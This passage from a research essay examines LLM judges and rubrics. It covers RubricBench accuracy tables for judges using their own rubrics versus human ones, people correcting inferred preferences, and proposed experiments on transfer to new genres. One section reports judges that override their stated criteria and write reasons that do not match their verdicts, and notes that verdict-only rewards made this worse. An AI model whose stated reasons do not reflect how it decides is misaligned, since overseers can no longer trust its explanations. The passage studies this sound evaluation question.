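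These experiments varied the subject matter but used only technical or factual tasks, so they provide little evidence on whether rubrics learned on research plans would help with fiction.

### Who writes the rubric?

A sceptic can object that whoever writes a rubric still has to know what readers of a new genre want, and that a model trained on other genres may write the wrong criteria.

RubricBench strongly supports this objection. Its 1,147 pairs are hard by design, and in many the worse answer is longer, tidier or more confident. Annotators wrote rubrics from the instructions without seeing the answers. Zhang and colleagues then tested the same judges with no rubric, with rubrics the judges had written, and with the annotators' rubrics.

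| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

All seven judges tested scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Depending on the method, the models' rubrics contained only 26–54% of the human criteria, and more than half of their items matched no human criterion. Generating more rubrics didn't help. The difference was largest on safety questions, where one method using Gemini-3-Flash scored 25% with its own rubrics and 91% with human ones. Some of the model's rubrics presumably left out the need to refuse. A reward model trained on Arena visitors' votes learned a similar fault, so stating criteria doesn't prevent a judge from using the wrong ones.

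The human rubric is itself new feedback, because a person who writes five criteria for a prompt has already done much of the judging. A score of 85% shows that a judge can apply those criteria, but not that they transferred from another domain or genre. Rubrics derived from preference data have the same problem. *OpenRubrics* (2025) generates rubrics from preferred and rejected answers and keeps those that agree with the preference label, which could preserve a bias in the labels as easily as a good criterion.

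The best reply is that people can read a rubric and correct it. Machine-learning experts rated 84% of the items in Goel and colleagues' automatically extracted rubrics as necessary for a good plan. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested correction in two pre-registered experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each with about 450 people. Participants made choices, read a plain-language description of the preferences a model had inferred from them, and could edit the description. Their edits improved predictions of choices the model had not seen.

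Correction has limits because the named preferences in that study captured 14–17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for language models' answers. Much of the remaining variation may not matter to readers, but some of it could be differences in style that nobody managed to name.

Correcting a judge's criteria may take little human effort. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% on RubricBench with only two human criteria per prompt, compared with 58.0% using its own rubrics. But those criteria were specific to each prompt, and a developer entering a new genre would want a few criteria that work for every prompt in it.

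### Do the written reasons decide the verdict?

A judge might also reach its verdict without using its stated criteria and write reasons to match. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which judges overrode their own findings. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge wrote that the second answer failed this requirement, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

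Training on verdicts alone can make such mismatches more common. Chen, Huang and colleagues compared judges' reasons with reference reasons based on human explanations from HelpSteer3. The last column gives the rate of correct verdicts that lacked matching reasons.

| Training | Correct verdicts (%) | Reference reasons found (%) | Correct without matching reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 74.5 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
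| Then rewards for verdicts only | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.5 |
| Then the full RightDiff reward | 77.7 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

Rewarding only the verdict slightly improved accuracy but made the judges' reasons much worse, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the decline. If those judges were relying on surface features of the source data, they could fail in a new domain without their explanations revealing the risk beforehand.

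The full reward reversed the decline, but the last two columns measure how closely the judge's reasons resemble the reference reasons, and the reward encouraged that resemblance. A judge could still settle on an answer first and then produce the expected explanation. Li and colleagues have somewhat different evidence that their judge's critiques have useful content. Other models improved their answers more when revising with EnGRICH's critiques than with critiques from judges trained in other ways.

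Changing the criteria is a better test of whether they affect the verdict. On RubricBench, changing only the rubric, with the same judge and answers, raised accuracy by more than 20 points. In *Rationale Matters* (2026), which studied judges of images and text, rubrics from a specially trained model improved the verdicts of other judges with different designs and sizes. These results show that criteria supplied to a judge can influence its verdict. Reasons a judge writes for itself may affect the verdict differently, and the conflicting results on reasoning in WritingPreferenceBench and LitBench don't settle whether they do.

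### Separating the criteria from the writing

A useful experiment would train three judges from the same base model on the same pairs of chat answers. One would give only a score, one would write a critique, and one would write a rubric first. Researchers would then test the judges on a genre absent from the training data, such as advertising copy. Readers of that genre would choose the better text in each test pair, and the test set would be balanced so that the longer text wins half the time.

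Each judge should see every pair under four conditions: with no rubric, with the rubric the third judge wrote, with one written by a reader of the genre who hasn't seen the answers, and with one written for an unrelated prompt. The scalar judge would get the rubric in its prompt, and RMGAP suggests that it could use one. If it improved as much as the other judges, the benefit would come from having the criteria, not from writing them out. If the third judge's own rubrics gave it a larger lead over the scalar judge on advertising than on chat, stating criteria would have helped with transfer. If only the readers' rubrics helped, the new genre would still need human feedback, but perhaps a few sentences instead of thousands of pairs.

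Researchers could test whether a judge's stated reasons affect its verdict by stopping it just before the verdict and editing what it has written, for example by reversing its finding about which advertisement makes the clearer offer. They would then let it finish and see whether the verdict changes more often than it does after an edit of the same size to an unimportant sentence. If it changed about equally often after both kinds of edit, the judge would be deciding on some other basis, and its explanation would be a poor guide to its verdicts in other genres.
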